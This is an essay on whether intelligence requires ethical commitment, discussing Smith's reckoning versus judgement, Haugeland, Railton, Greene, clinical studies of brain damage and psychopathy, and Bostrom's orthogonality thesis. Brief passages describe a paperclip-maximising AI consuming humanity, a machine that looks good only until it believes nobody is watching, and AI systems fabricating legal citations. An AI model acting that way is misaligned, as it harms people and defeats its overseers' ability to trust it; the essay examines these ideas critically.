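Bronowski didn't think scientists were especially good people. Nerlich (2013), in *The values of science as a cultural institution*, quotes him saying that the values of science come from its practice and not from "the virtues of its members". She compares him with the sociologist Harry Collins, who denies that honesty and integrity are necessary for good scientific work but thinks they form science as an institution. In *The Real Responsibilities of the Scientist* (1956), Bronowski also concedes that scientists are too fallible to refuse war work as a group.

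If the values belong to the practice of science, an individual scientist can lack them. A chemist willing to fake a result may still publish a true one, and her rivals will check whatever she publishes. Polanyi's *The Republic of Science* suggests how much each scientist depends on the others. He says that scientists cut off from each other would keep working for a while on the problems they already had, but would soon exhaust them.

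A machine could therefore contribute to new knowledge without caring about truth, as long as something else caught its mistakes, as Lean already does for proofs. Deutsch might say that such a machine doesn't really think, because others supply the criticism. But if Polanyi is right, human scientists can't do without other people's criticism for long either.

Bronowski called it a fallacy that machines would do science best, because science advances through people's mistakes and their willingness to correct them. But machines make mistakes too, and they could correct them without a conscience. Research machines working together would need some protection against false reports, but they could check the reports instead of relying on each other's honesty, just as a shop can check whether a banknote is forged without trusting the customer.

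## Is ethical commitment part of good judgement?

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Toronto who died in 2025, expected machines to become extraordinarily good at tasks like checking proofs. But he thought they would lack judgement, the standard he believed human thinking should aspire to. He held that judgement requires ethical commitment. His argument starts from what it takes to think about something real, so unlike Bronowski's, it applies even to a thinker working alone.

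### Reckoning and judgement

In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the theme of his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Smith distinguishes two kinds of intelligence. Reckoning is the calculating kind that computers excel at. Judgement is "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and it suits the situation at hand. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell explains in a tribute to Smith, *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (2026), that "dispassionate" here means fair and open-minded, not indifferent.

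A system reckons when it manipulates representations, such as numbers, words or images, without understanding what they represent. Early AI programs did this with rules and categories that their programmers supplied. Hauser's review of *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* mentions the kind of program that might recommend boiling an infected kidney, which would cure the infection but kill the patient.

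Later systems find patterns in huge amounts of data, and Smith considered this an advance because the world doesn't come divided into distinct objects. The London Review of Books' *Insanely Complicated, Hopelessly Inadequate* describes his example of Georgian Bay in Ontario. A map shows separate islands, but in an aerial photograph that also shows the land under the water, it is hard to tell where each island ends or even how many there are. Smith called dividing the world into objects "registering" it. Neural networks can do some of this themselves, but he thought they were still only reckoning, because they deal with their inputs and not with the world the inputs came from.

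Smith makes the constitutive claim that caring and being accountable are part of what he calls genuine intelligence, the kind a machine would need to equal people. He also counts reckoning as a kind of intelligence, so he accepts that something without ethics can be intelligent in that sense.

### A diagnosis that fits the data

Suppose a hospital's diagnostic system receives a blood count for a patient called Owen. It shows severe anaemia, so the system recommends an urgent transfusion. The diagnosis fits the data, but a nurse has put Owen's label on somebody else's blood. When the doctor arrives, she finds Owen pink-cheeked and slightly out of breath from racing his grandson up the stairs. She decides the result must be wrong and orders another test.

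*Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) quotes an example of a similar mistake from Smith's book. A user tells a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in its drive, but someone swaps the stick just before the copying starts. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick because it cannot distinguish the stick the user meant from whichever one is in the drive. Similarly, the hospital system cannot distinguish Owen's blood from the blood in the tube with his name on it.

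In *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, a Scientific American article, Smith (2019) writes that a person would instead look for a mistake in their own understanding. If his coffee cup seemed to leap two inches into the air, he wouldn't believe it, because he knows that impossible things don't happen. He would suspect that he had blinked, that somebody had jostled the desk, or that there had been an earthquake.

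Smith concludes from this that thinkers have to care. To think about Owen himself, and not just process his file, the doctor must go by the facts about Owen when the file conflicts with them. She must see the conflict as a mistake she ought to correct, and she would do so only if she cared about being right. Smith adds that something must be at stake for the thinker, who must be vulnerable to real threats. A system to which nothing matters has no reason of its own to prefer a true diagnosis to one that merely matches the file.

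Programmers could make the system compare every blood count with the patient's earlier results and flag sudden changes, which would catch some swapped labels. Smith would reply that no list of checks can include everything relevant. He compares a system that relies on such a list to a child who allows a catastrophe and then protests, "But I did everything you said!" We leave adults in charge of children partly because adults notice when instructions no longer make sense.

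How much of this gap better reckoning could close is an empirical question, but one real case suggests it could be quite a lot. Family doctors used to post the mistakes of Babylon Health, an app that advised patients on whether to seek help. According to the London Review of Books, it told a 67-year-old smoker with sudden chest pain that the cause was probably gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. Babylon's researchers found a related problem in a system of this type. It might infer from a patient's chest pain that he was obese, and then suggest diabetes, which is common in obese people but wouldn't explain the pain. They improved the diagnoses without making the program care about anything, by having it work out how the symptoms would change if each possible illness were cured. The improvement was greatest in cases that doctors found difficult.

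### Weizenbaum and Haugeland

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had contrasted judgement with calculation decades earlier. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that we shouldn't give computers tasks that demand wisdom. John McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum thought it was obscene even to ask the question. His objection was about which tasks we ought to give computers, so it would apply even to a machine that reached the same verdicts as a good judge.

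The philosopher John Haugeland, a friend of Smith's, supplied the idea that thinkers must care. He complained that computers "don't give a damn". According to Lancaster University's course notes *The Prospects for AI*, he thought computers have no sense of self that an experience could diminish or enlarge. Some stories make sense only to somebody who knows what guilt, shame or embarrassment is like, and he thought that even translating such a story into German would require understanding why it was embarrassing. *Haugeland’s understanding* (2025) takes "giving a damn" to include the capacity to take responsibility, and treats it as a condition of understanding anything.

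The translation example has not held up as a prediction about performance. Language models now translate embarrassing stories quite well and can usually explain what was embarrassing about them. Haugeland's defenders can still say that the models don't understand the stories, but then they can't use translation as a test of understanding.

### Does caring about the truth mean caring about people?

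Even if Smith is right that a thinker must care whether its beliefs are true, such a thinker might not care about anybody's welfare. For example, a poisoner who wants to kill a woman without leaving a trace needs to know how well her kidneys work, so he too would be suspicious of a blood test that didn't match the woman in front of him. He can tell appearance from reality, he revises his beliefs to fit reality, and he will go to prison if he gets it wrong. He therefore seems to meet all of Smith's conditions for thinking about something real.

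Smith would also deny that the poisoner has good judgement, but for a different reason. In a passage that Keer quotes, he says we find judgement missing in people who ignore the consequences of their actions and fail to uphold "the highest principles of justice and humanity". He compares it to phronesis, the ancient Greek idea of practical wisdom. Keer finds it hard to see how this everyday sense fits with Smith's more technical points about representing objects. Her difficulty seems to reflect a gap in the argument. The USB stick example shows at most that a thinker must be committed to the truth, while the ethical commitment comes from the ordinary meaning of "good judgement".

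Smith might reply that judgement requires commitment to the world as a whole. In Scientific American he says that a system with judgement treats the things it registers, and the society around it, "with deference and humility". But the poisoner already shows deference if that means accepting the facts about the woman. If it means respecting her interests, Smith has added a moral premise, much as Kant's premise supplied the morality in Allen Wood's argument.

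A bolder reply is that moral facts are part of the world too. If it is a fact that the woman's death would be terrible, somebody committed to the whole truth has to accept it. If there are such facts, Smith could conclude that good judgement requires moral competence. To show that it also requires moral motivation, he would need motivational internalism, because otherwise the poisoner could agree that her death would be terrible and poison her anyway.

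Requiring a thinker to have something at stake doesn't help either. Schrier's 2021 review, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith*, suggests that AI may lack "a body to suffer the consequences" rather than brains. But if engineers built a machine that broke down whenever it made a wrong diagnosis, it would have a self-interested reason to be accurate, just as Kant's shopkeeper has a self-interested reason to be honest. Owen's doctor, by contrast, won't fall ill if she misdiagnoses him, and we admire her for caring about the diagnosis for his sake.

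A looser connection is easier to defend. Ethical commitment may usually improve judgement, even if it isn't part of what judgement is, because people who care about others often notice facts that other people miss. Once Owen's doctor has ruled out anaemia, she could stop there if she cared only about diagnosing him correctly. But the blood came from someone else, who is dangerously ill without anybody knowing. A doctor who cares about her patients will probably think of this quickly and start looking for that person.

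### How many people would meet the standard?

In *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, Pamuk (2023) objects that Smith's conception of judgement is highly idealised. Smith admits that people often fail to think fairly or act responsibly, but he replies that when we complain about the quality of public debate, we show that we haven't forgotten the standard.

Pamuk doesn't find this reassuring, because Smith also draws practical conclusions. He says that until machines are genuinely intelligent, we should use them only if we are prepared to take responsibility for every category, inference and piece of data they rely on. Pamuk says that to decide whether a person or a machine should do a job, we need to know how often people exercise good judgement and how much harm a mistake by either would do. Hauser makes a similar point about prejudice, which people had long before anyone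 found it in an algorithm. Putting a person in charge of a biased system may only add a second source of bias.

This is a stronger objection to Smith's advice than to his definition. A tired doctor who transfuses Owen without looking at him still has the capacity for judgement, which is why her colleagues would reproach her for not using it. Smith can define genuine intelligence by that capacity. But it doesn't help Owen much unless the doctor on duty uses it and looks at him.

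Pamuk also points out that some moral theories don't need what Smith describes. Utilitarians think the right action is the one with the best overall consequences. Finding it is a kind of calculation, which a machine with enough data might do better than we can. So moral competence may not require the commitment Smith has in mind. The argument is less persuasive in Owen's case, because even the best calculation will go wrong if nobody notices that the data came from the wrong person.

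### Hattiangadi's ersatz-AGI

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi makes moral capacity a condition of general intelligence more directly than Smith does. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a seminar at the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm, she criticised the assumption that a machine needs only to behave intelligently to be as intelligent as a human. She argued that engineers who make this assumption will probably build an "ersatz-AGI", which mimics intelligent behaviour without the capacities that human intelligence consists of, in particular the capacity for moral action.

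In her abstract, Hattiangadi promises a new account of distinctively human intelligence and a blueprint for a "true and moral AGI", but she doesn't say why moral capacity belongs in that account. Her research project on the subject runs until 2028, according to the Institute for Futures Studies, so she may still publish the full argument.

An argument that intelligence requires morality will have to show both that behaviour isn't enough for intelligence and that what's missing is moral. Someone could accept the first claim but think the missing ingredient is understanding or consciousness. The phrase "distinctively human" doesn't settle the matter, because many distinctively human traits, such as blushing, aren't part of intelligence, and a machine can be as intelligent as we are without sharing them.

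Functionalists would dispute even the first point. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour and other mental states, so anything that plays the role of understanding is understanding. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, blames this theory for the claim, made in *Nature* that year, that AGI has already arrived. A related reply is that we can test only performance. If no behaviour could reveal that a machine lacked the capacity for moral action, we would have no better evidence that our neighbours have it. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel (2023), in *ChatGPT*, go further and question whether debates about language models should rely on a distinction between appearance and reality, which the idea of an "ersatz" AGI requires.

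But functionalism doesn't imply that passing a test is enough. According to the Marcus and Amalia Wallenberg Foundation's *Studies of artificial general intelligence*, Hattiangadi objects that many benchmarks test only performance and so can't distinguish imitation from the real thing. A functionalist can agree, since two machines may give the same answers in an exam and behave differently elsewhere. Kant's shopkeeper, for example, looks honest until he discovers that he can cheat safely. Examiners could learn more by varying a machine's incentives, or by making it believe that nobody is watching. If it still acted well in every situation anyone could devise, calling it an imitation would make little difference to its patients, though the distinction might greatly affect whether we could blame it.

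### When could we blame a machine?

In *What are the moral implications of intelligent AGI?*, an excerpt from one of her books, Boden starts with a machine that is already as intelligent as a human and asks whether we should accept it into our moral community. Deutsch thinks such a machine would be a person, but Boden doesn't consider the matter settled. Accepting it would mean respecting its interests, judging its actions morally and arguing with it about what is right.

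Boden says that judging a machine's actions would make sense only if praise and blame could affect its decisions. She suggests it might learn to behave well as an infant or a dog does, or to be considerate as an older child is. Even punishment might be justified if it worked. But responding to praise and blame is not enough to show moral agency, since scolding changes what a dog does too. Boden also connects responsibility to freedom, a self and conscious agency.

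She describes an account on which freedom is a matter of complexity. A female cricket finds a mate by a fixed reflex, whereas a woman looking for a partner has many strategies and other aims, and can plan, rank her preferences and imagine how things might have gone otherwise. A human-level AGI would have these abilities too, so it could be free in the same way, unless freedom also requires conscious experience. Its self might similarly be a lasting structure in the program that organises its actions around its preferences and values.

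However, we could distinguish what the machine chose freely from what it did under constraint only if we could make sense of its having motives that mattered to it. Boden calls this "a very big" if. The doubt is much the same as Haugeland's, but he thought that a machine that didn't care couldn't understand, whereas Boden allows us to imagine one that is as intelligent as we are and then ask whether anything matters to it. If nothing does, the machine may still be intelligent, but we would have to blame somebody else for what it did.

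### How Smith's predictions have fared

Smith was clearly right to predict that AI would produce "world-changing reckoning systems". As examples, Mitchell mentions gold medals in mathematics competitions, complex computer code, predictions of protein structure and fluent conversation. People still disagree about Smith's other prediction, that no approach then in use or in prospect would lead to judgement. Mitchell thinks it remains true in 2026. The University of Toronto's *Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher at heart* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Güven Güzeldere as saying that language models have fulfilled Smith's critique, not outrun it. Mitchell and Güzeldere were both speaking at an event in Smith's honour.

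Smith's friend Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, disagreed with him, and says in the University of Toronto's *In Memoriam* that chatbots understand what they are saying "in the same way as we understand it". If Hinton is right, Smith was wrong to think that reckoning systems can't understand. That wouldn't mean they care, unless Smith was right that understanding requires caring.

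One version of the second prediction has already failed. Schrier took Smith's argument to imply that no existing algorithm could, even in principle, balk at an impossible input or express moral outrage. Chatbots now do both, though not reliably. They often point out false assumptions in questions, and they refuse some requests on moral grounds. Smith's defenders can say that these are only words and that nothing matters to the machine. They may be right, but if no behaviour would count as evidence against the prediction, chatbots' remaining mistakes can't count as evidence for it.

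One of Smith's two fears, both of which Mitchell shares, was that we would rely on reckoning where we need judgement. A lawyer who commented on Mitchell's tribute reports that this is already happening in New York, where attorneys have failed to check references to cases that an AI system made up. This is one person's testimony. The lawyers he describes were capable of judgement but didn't use it, which is what Pamuk was worried about.

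He also feared that machines would impress us so much that we would come to expect people to think like them. The history Pamuk recounts gives this fear mixed support. She thinks calculation had begun to displace judgement in politics long before modern AI. But in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries people regarded feats of mental arithmetic as signs of genius, and they began to dismiss calculation as mindless work once machines could do it.

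## Do intellectual and moral abilities depend on each other in people?

People are the only creatures known to have both general intelligence and a conscience, so they are the obvious case to study for a connection between the two. The two develop together in childhood and draw on many of the same skills. But brain damage can severely impair a person's moral abilities without lowering their IQ, and intelligent people behave only slightly better than others, if at all.

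### Darwin's social animals

In 1871 Charles Darwin proposed that any animal with "well-marked social instincts", including affection between parents and children, would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect was nearly as powerful as ours. The online archive Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces the passage.

Darwin's explanation starts from a conflict between instincts. A swallow may abandon her chicks when the urge to migrate becomes too strong. Darwin imagined a swallow with a much more active mind. When she reached the south, the urge to migrate would be gone, and she would be unable to stop picturing her chicks dying of cold and hunger. She would feel remorse, but only because her parental instinct made the picture painful.

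Intellect alone is therefore not enough to produce a conscience. Octopuses are clever but mostly solitary, and some eat each other. A highly intelligent octopus might remember eating another octopus without regret. The Darwin Correspondence Project quotes an early notebook in which Darwin says that social instincts consist of a feeling of "love & sympathy or benevolence". An animal with such feelings already has something close to moral motivation, at least towards its companions. Darwin thought that this kindness comes from the social instincts and that intellect turns it into conscience.

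Darwin did not expect every conscience to approve of the same things. In *The descent of man*, he imagines people brought up exactly like hive-bees, and says that unmarried women would then think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers".

### Ayala's three conditions

The biologist Francisco Ayala relies much more on intellect. Ayala (2010), in *The Difference of Being Human*, quotes Darwin's proposition, social instincts included, but takes it to mean that a moral sense follows necessarily from high intelligence. He thinks that a being capable of ethics needs three abilities, and that our intelligence gives us all of them:

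1. It can foresee the consequences of its actions. Pulling a trigger is wrong only because of what the bullet will do, so somebody who couldn't foresee that couldn't judge the act.
2. It can make value judgements.
3. It can choose between different courses of action.

Ayala traces the first ability to toolmaking. Walking upright freed our ancestors' hands to make tools, which requires seeing a stone as a means to a future end. Santa Clara University's *biological evolution and moral conscience*, a report of one of his talks, says that he linked the second ability to our habit of categorising things. On his account, natural selection favoured intelligence because it was useful, and morality came with it as a by-product. The content of a moral code comes mostly from culture, much as everyone can learn a language but culture determines which one.

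Ayala's three conditions may be necessary for morality, but they don't guarantee it. A torturer who designs a better rack meets all three, because he foresees what the rack will do, judges this design better than the last, and could have built something else. Ayala defines moral behaviour as taking account of one's effect on others "in a sympathetic way", but none of his conditions requires sympathy, and the value judgements in the second condition needn't be moral ones.

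Even if intellectual and moral abilities always occurred together in people, morality could be a by-product of intelligence rather than a requirement for it. Our blood is red because of the iron compound that carries oxygen, but the redness doesn't help to carry it. Octopuses use a copper compound, which makes their blood blue. Similarly, morality might accompany every human intellect without being necessary for other kinds.

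### Learning what matters to others

The philosopher Peter Railton argues for a closer connection, in which people become intelligent partly through the same learning that makes them morally sensitive. In *Moral Learning as a Fundamental Cognitive Capacity*, he first explains that animals looking for food build models of their surroundings that include expectations about value as well as fact. A rat can learn that the left-hand tunnel leads to water, and how much the water is worth to it, without needing separate faculties for facts and values.

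Railton (2020) extends this to children in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*. A baby depends on other people for almost everything, so she has good reason to predict what they will do. By nine months she can work out people's goals from their behaviour, and by sixteen months she can connect means with ends and follow other people's attention. She may begin by assuming that other minds are like her own, but she then predicts badly, because other people want and know different things. She predicts better if she represents their wants and beliefs separately from hers.

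Railton compares this with how animals represent space. An animal can map its territory from where it stands, but it can also make a map that doesn't depend on its own position, which helps it plan new routes. Similarly, a child watches how adults treat each other, not just how they treat her, because this helps her decide whom to imitate.

By now she has learned much of what ethical judgement requires. She can tell what other people care about, how an action is likely to affect them, whether somebody meant to do it and who can be trusted. Three- and four-year-olds in many cultures will resist an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair, and will give that as their reason. Children who are better at understanding other minds also get on better with their peers, even when researchers control for other abilities.

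Railton adds that learning depends on trust. A baby who refused to rely on her eyes until she had checked them could never begin, since she would need her eyes to check them. She has to trust other people in much the same way, and correct her mistakes later. Toddlers also help strangers finish tasks without being promised a reward. According to Railton, a two-year-old is about as good at solving problems alone as a chimpanzee of the same age. But two-year-olds spontaneously join in shared tasks and divide the proceeds, which even adult chimpanzees don't do. He thinks this cooperation made language and culture possible, and so most of what we call human intelligence.

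If Railton is right, a person's moral sensitivity is "not easily removed without serious impairment of other aspects of general intelligence". Brain imaging gives this view some support. When people make ethical judgements, they rely heavily on a network of regions that they also use to remember events, imagine the future and work out what others are thinking. Railton admits that it is too early for a definitive picture. Sharing a network also doesn't make two abilities inseparable, since someone can forget how to whistle and still be able to speak.

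The argument works better for moral competence than for moral motivation. A con artist needs to know what his victim hopes for, what she fears and whom she trusts. The learning that Railton describes would teach him all this, because a person can predict what others want without caring whether they get it.

Railton replies that manipulative people can exploit a community but couldn't build one. In experiments where people decide how much to trust each other with money, manipulative people are more likely to play purely for profit, but this strategy doesn't predominate in any known society. He also asks how well self-driving cars would learn if each one used its data only to gain an advantage over the others. But this argument, like Polanyi's point that scientists depend on each other, is about communities. A manipulative person can still be highly intelligent, as long as most of the people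 who taught him were honest.

In the working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton state the conclusion more boldly, writing that general intelligence, whether human or artificial, "cannot be divorced from social intelligence and capacities for ethical decision-making". They reason that people solve many of their problems with others, so moral abilities are among our general problem-solving skills. For example, an engineer who couldn't see why the neighbours objected to her dam would be bad at part of her job.

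However, they concede that evolution favoured helpful dispositions in humans over a very long time, and that AI systems have had no such history. Toddlers who help strangers seem to have started with some kindness, as Darwin's social animals did. If the learning leads to good behaviour only in creatures that start with some kindness, studies of children can't show that a different kind of learner would come to care about anybody. Chai and Railton call the arrival of many capable agents without these dispositions "a problem of unknown dimensions".

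### What kind of person would do that?

Railton also asked his students at the University of Michigan about trolley problems. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In one version, you can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker instead. About 80 per cent of his students said you should. In another, you can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path, and about 75 per cent said you shouldn't.

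Some psychologists attribute the difference to an automatic emotional reaction to the thought of killing somebody with your own muscles. Railton tested this with two more cases. In the first, you beckon to a large man across the track, who steps in front of the trolley and dies, saving the five. You never touch him, but 60 to 70 per cent still say you shouldn't do it. In the second, you wave the five workers off the track, but another man sees you, steps onto it and dies. In this case, 70 to 90 per cent say you should wave.

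Railton then asked his students how they would feel about a roommate who had done each of these things. Most said pulling the lever or waving wouldn't change how much they trusted the roommate. But 70 to 80 per cent would trust a roommate less for pushing the man, and the answers about beckoning were almost the same. Only about 5 per cent would trust the pusher more, although at least 25 per cent had said pushing was right. Railton suggests that when people judge an action, they imagine what sort of person would do it.

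He acknowledges that these were classroom polls, not controlled experiments. But if his interpretation is right, even a quick moral judgement uses a great deal of knowledge about people. That would make it hard to judge moral questions well without understanding other people, but it wouldn't show that anyone who understands others must be morally good.

### Can we trust what we have learned?

The psychologist Joshua Greene accepts that we learn most of our moral intuitions, but thinks we give them too much credit. In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, Greene (2017) replies to an earlier paper in which Railton defended their reliability. Greene says a learner needs good data, meaning experiences that resemble the situations it will face later, and good training, meaning rewards that match what is really worth having.

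Greene illustrates the first requirement with an experiment in which a hungry rat is trained to press a lever for food and then allowed to eat until it is full. When the rat is put back in the apparatus, it may go on pressing the lever. It has learned that pressing is good and no longer takes account of why. Greene imagines a philosophical rat explaining that it presses from a sense of duty. He thinks our horror at pushing the man off the footbridge may be similar. Pushing people off high places is nearly always terrible, and the feeling persists in an imaginary case where it would save lives.

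Railton's hero in the earlier paper is a defence lawyer in a murder trial. She senses that she is losing the jury, drops her usual detached manner, speaks from the heart and wins. Greene changes the story by giving her a more skilful opponent, a prosecutor who senses the jurors' racial fears, plays on them without mentioning race, and gets an innocent man convicted. He has the same social skill as the defence lawyer and learned it in the same way.

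Greene thinks that moral intuitions work fairly well within a group, where they restrain selfishness, but badly between groups, because each group trains its members to favour its own side. A bright child in a slave-owning town would quickly learn what her neighbours considered decent. Greene says that he and Railton disagree mainly about emphasis, since Railton also accepts that biased experience produces biased intuitions. But Greene's criticism means that Railton's argument can show at most that learning from other people makes us responsive to what they treat as moral, which may be wrong.

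### When brain damage leaves IQ intact

If moral sensitivity were inseparable from intelligence, a brain injury that impaired one should also impair the other. The best-known test of this involves damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region in the middle of the front of the brain, just above the eyes.

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described an accountant, known as EVR, who had lost much of this region in an operation to remove a tumour. He had been a respected employee and a settled family man. After the operation his IQ was still well above average, but he could spend hours choosing a restaurant. He went bankrupt in a venture with a disreputable partner, lost several jobs, and married and divorced again within a few years.

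EVR could also still reason about morality. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio gave him tests in which he had to think of solutions to social problems, predict their consequences and discuss moral dilemmas. He did at least as well as healthy people. According to Damasio, EVR listed many possible actions and then said he still wouldn't know what to do.

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues studied this kind of trouble with a card game in 1994. Two of the four decks pay $100 a card, but occasional heavy losses leave the player $250 worse off after every ten cards. The other two pay only $50 a card but leave the player $250 better off after every ten. Healthy players gradually move to the better decks, while patients with ventromedial damage tend to stay with the worse ones. These patients seem to have lost some of the ability to learn about value that Railton's argument starts from, although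 their IQ is hardly affected.

Their moral judgements can change too. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave 50 imaginary situations to six patients with damage to this region on both sides of the brain, twelve patients with damage elsewhere and twelve healthy people. In one dilemma, villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill them all if they hear a baby crying, and the only way to silence the baby is to smother it. The six patients were more likely than either of the other groups to approve of such acts. Their answers were normal when the dilemma didn't involve directly harming somebody, and when nearly everyone agreed the harm was wrong.

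It isn't obvious that the patients judged worse. A utilitarian would say that smothering the baby is right because the baby would otherwise die with everybody else. Greene thinks the feeling that stops most people is often misleading, whereas Railton's students would probably distrust anybody who lacked it. The experiment does show that a person's moral verdicts can change while general intelligence stays normal.

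All these patients had grown up with healthy brains, so they could have kept moral knowledge they had learned earlier. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues reported on two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were sixteen months old. Both had broadly normal scores on intelligence tests. But they stole, lied and showed little remorse, and unlike EVR they reasoned badly about moral dilemmas, mostly considering how to avoid punishment. These cases suggest that a child can acquire ordinary intelligence, as IQ tests measure it, without ordinary moral competence, though two people are too few to establish much, especially since their injuries weren't identical.

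A defender of Railton can say that IQ isn't the whole of general intelligence, which Railton defines as open-ended problem-solving. EVR couldn't solve the problem of keeping a job, so on that definition the injury harmed his intelligence as well as his conduct. This is a good reply, though it depends heavily on the definition. But EVR also had trouble choosing a restaurant, which suggests that he had lost a general ability to make decisions. His case therefore doesn't show that losing moral sensitivity made him less capable.

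### What psychopaths understand

Psychopathy is a condition marked by callousness, manipulation, impulsiveness and lack of remorse. Researchers usually assess prisoners for it with a checklist scored out of 40, and in North America the usual cutoff is 30. Railton cites evidence that psychopaths have trouble paying attention and controlling their impulses, and that they misjudge bad consequences, even for themselves. He takes this as a sign that losing moral sensitivity impairs general intelligence.

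Psychologists have tried to find out whether psychopaths understand morality. One test measures whether people distinguish between breaking a moral rule, such as by hitting another child, and breaking a convention, such as by talking in class. Even young children usually say that talking would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting would still be wrong. In 1995 James Blair gave a test of this kind to ten psychopaths and ten other men, all in secure hospitals. The psychopaths drew much less of a distinction. Surprisingly, they treated the conventional offences as seriously as the moral ones. Blair suggested that they might have been trying to show that they had reformed.

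In a 2012 study of 109 prisoners, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl used a test that prisoners couldn't do well on by condemning everything. They told the prisoners that most people considered exactly half of the listed acts wrong even without a rule against them, and asked which ones these were. Overall psychopathy scores didn't predict how accurately the prisoners answered, although those with certain traits, including emotional coldness, did somewhat worse. In 2018 Jared Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld combined the available studies of psychopathy and moral judgement, and found correlations below 0.2.

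The philosopher Victor Kumar concluded in 2016 that psychopaths' capacity for moral judgement is impaired but not absent. They know which acts other people condemn, but may have a poor grasp of why those acts are wrong or how they differ from mere rule-breaking. If so, psychopaths understand morality partially, unlike people who understand it perfectly and don't care or people who don't understand it at all. Tests of moral understanding may also overstate their grasp, since somebody can learn which acts others call wrong without seeing anything wrong with them.

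### Do intelligent people behave better?

The clinical studies concern unusual people, so we can't use them to judge whether morality and intelligence usually go together. Researchers study that by comparing test scores across larger groups, and the results depend heavily on which kind of morality they measure.

Intelligent people tend to do better on tests of moral reasoning. In the Defining Issues Test, which the psychologist James Rest developed in the 1970s, people read dilemmas such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. They rate a list of considerations and choose the most important. They score higher for choosing considerations based on general principles rather than self-interest or convention. The list also includes meaningless items that sound impressive, to detect people who choose whatever sounds clever. Rest reported that scores usually correlate between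 0.2 and 0.5 with measures of intellectual ability.

Some of this may reflect skill with words. In 1995 Cheryl Sanders, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow found that gifted adolescents did better on the test than their classmates, but attributed the advantage to their greater verbal ability. Political views may also affect scores. In 1983 Nicholas Emler and colleagues found that conservative students scored higher when asked to answer as a left-wing radical would, so they could evidently recognise the high-scoring answers but didn't normally agree with them. A test like this measures how people justify decisions, which is only part of moral competence, and it can't measure whether they would act on what they say.

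Moral reasoning scores are somewhat related to behaviour. In 2006 Geert Jan Stams and colleagues combined 50 studies of young offenders and found that their moral reasoning was less mature than that of other young people by 0.76 of a standard deviation, so the average offender scored below about 78 per cent of the others. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for intelligence, so moral reasoning isn't just intelligence. But the difference was larger among offenders in custody, and the studies can't show how much immature reasoning led to crime and how much living in an institution held back their reasoning.

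When researchers compare intelligence directly with antisocial traits, the connection is much weaker. Railton supports his claim about psychopathy and intelligence with two studies, one of psychopathic men and one of adolescents in hospital. But in 2019 Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues combined a much larger body of research and found an average correlation of only about −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 48 per cent of people with above-average intelligence have above-average psychopathic traits, compared with 52 per cent of everyone else. In 2013 Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between intelligence and psychopathy, narcissism or manipulativeness across 48 samples. These results don't support the popular idea of the psychopath as an evil genius, but they also suggest that psychopathy comes with little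 of the general loss of intelligence that Railton describes.

Helpful behaviour is harder to measure. Economists often use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best overall if both cooperate, but each can gain by cheating the other. In 2008 Garett Jones compared 36 of these experiments, run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for each extra 100 points in their university's average SAT score. But he compared universities, not individuals, and their students may have differed in other ways, such as how well they knew each other.

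Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos avoided this problem in 2019 by sorting players by their scores on a reasoning test and having them play repeatedly against people with similar scores. The higher-scoring groups learned to cooperate much more. The effect was strong when cheating brought a quick profit but a larger loss later, which suggests that these players were better at foreseeing the loss. Kant's shopkeeper was honest out of the same kind of self-interest, and a player who thought this way would have no reason to cooperate in a single round with a stranger he would never meet again.

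## Could a highly intelligent system know what is right and not care?

People start life with some feeling for others, so we can't learn from studying them what a mind without any such feeling would want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that an artificial mind could want almost anything. In his best-known example, an AI system's only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Once it is far more capable than people, it turns everything it can reach into paperclips. That includes us, because our bodies contain useful material, even though the system has no hostility toward us.

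### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently. "More or less any level of intelligence", he writes, could "in principle be combined with more or less any final goal". The thesis is about which minds are possible, and doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a machine the goal they had chosen. "More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple mind couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to become unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

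Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental intelligence, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He distinguishes it from rationality with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his own pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he never minds pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be very good at planning his week around it.

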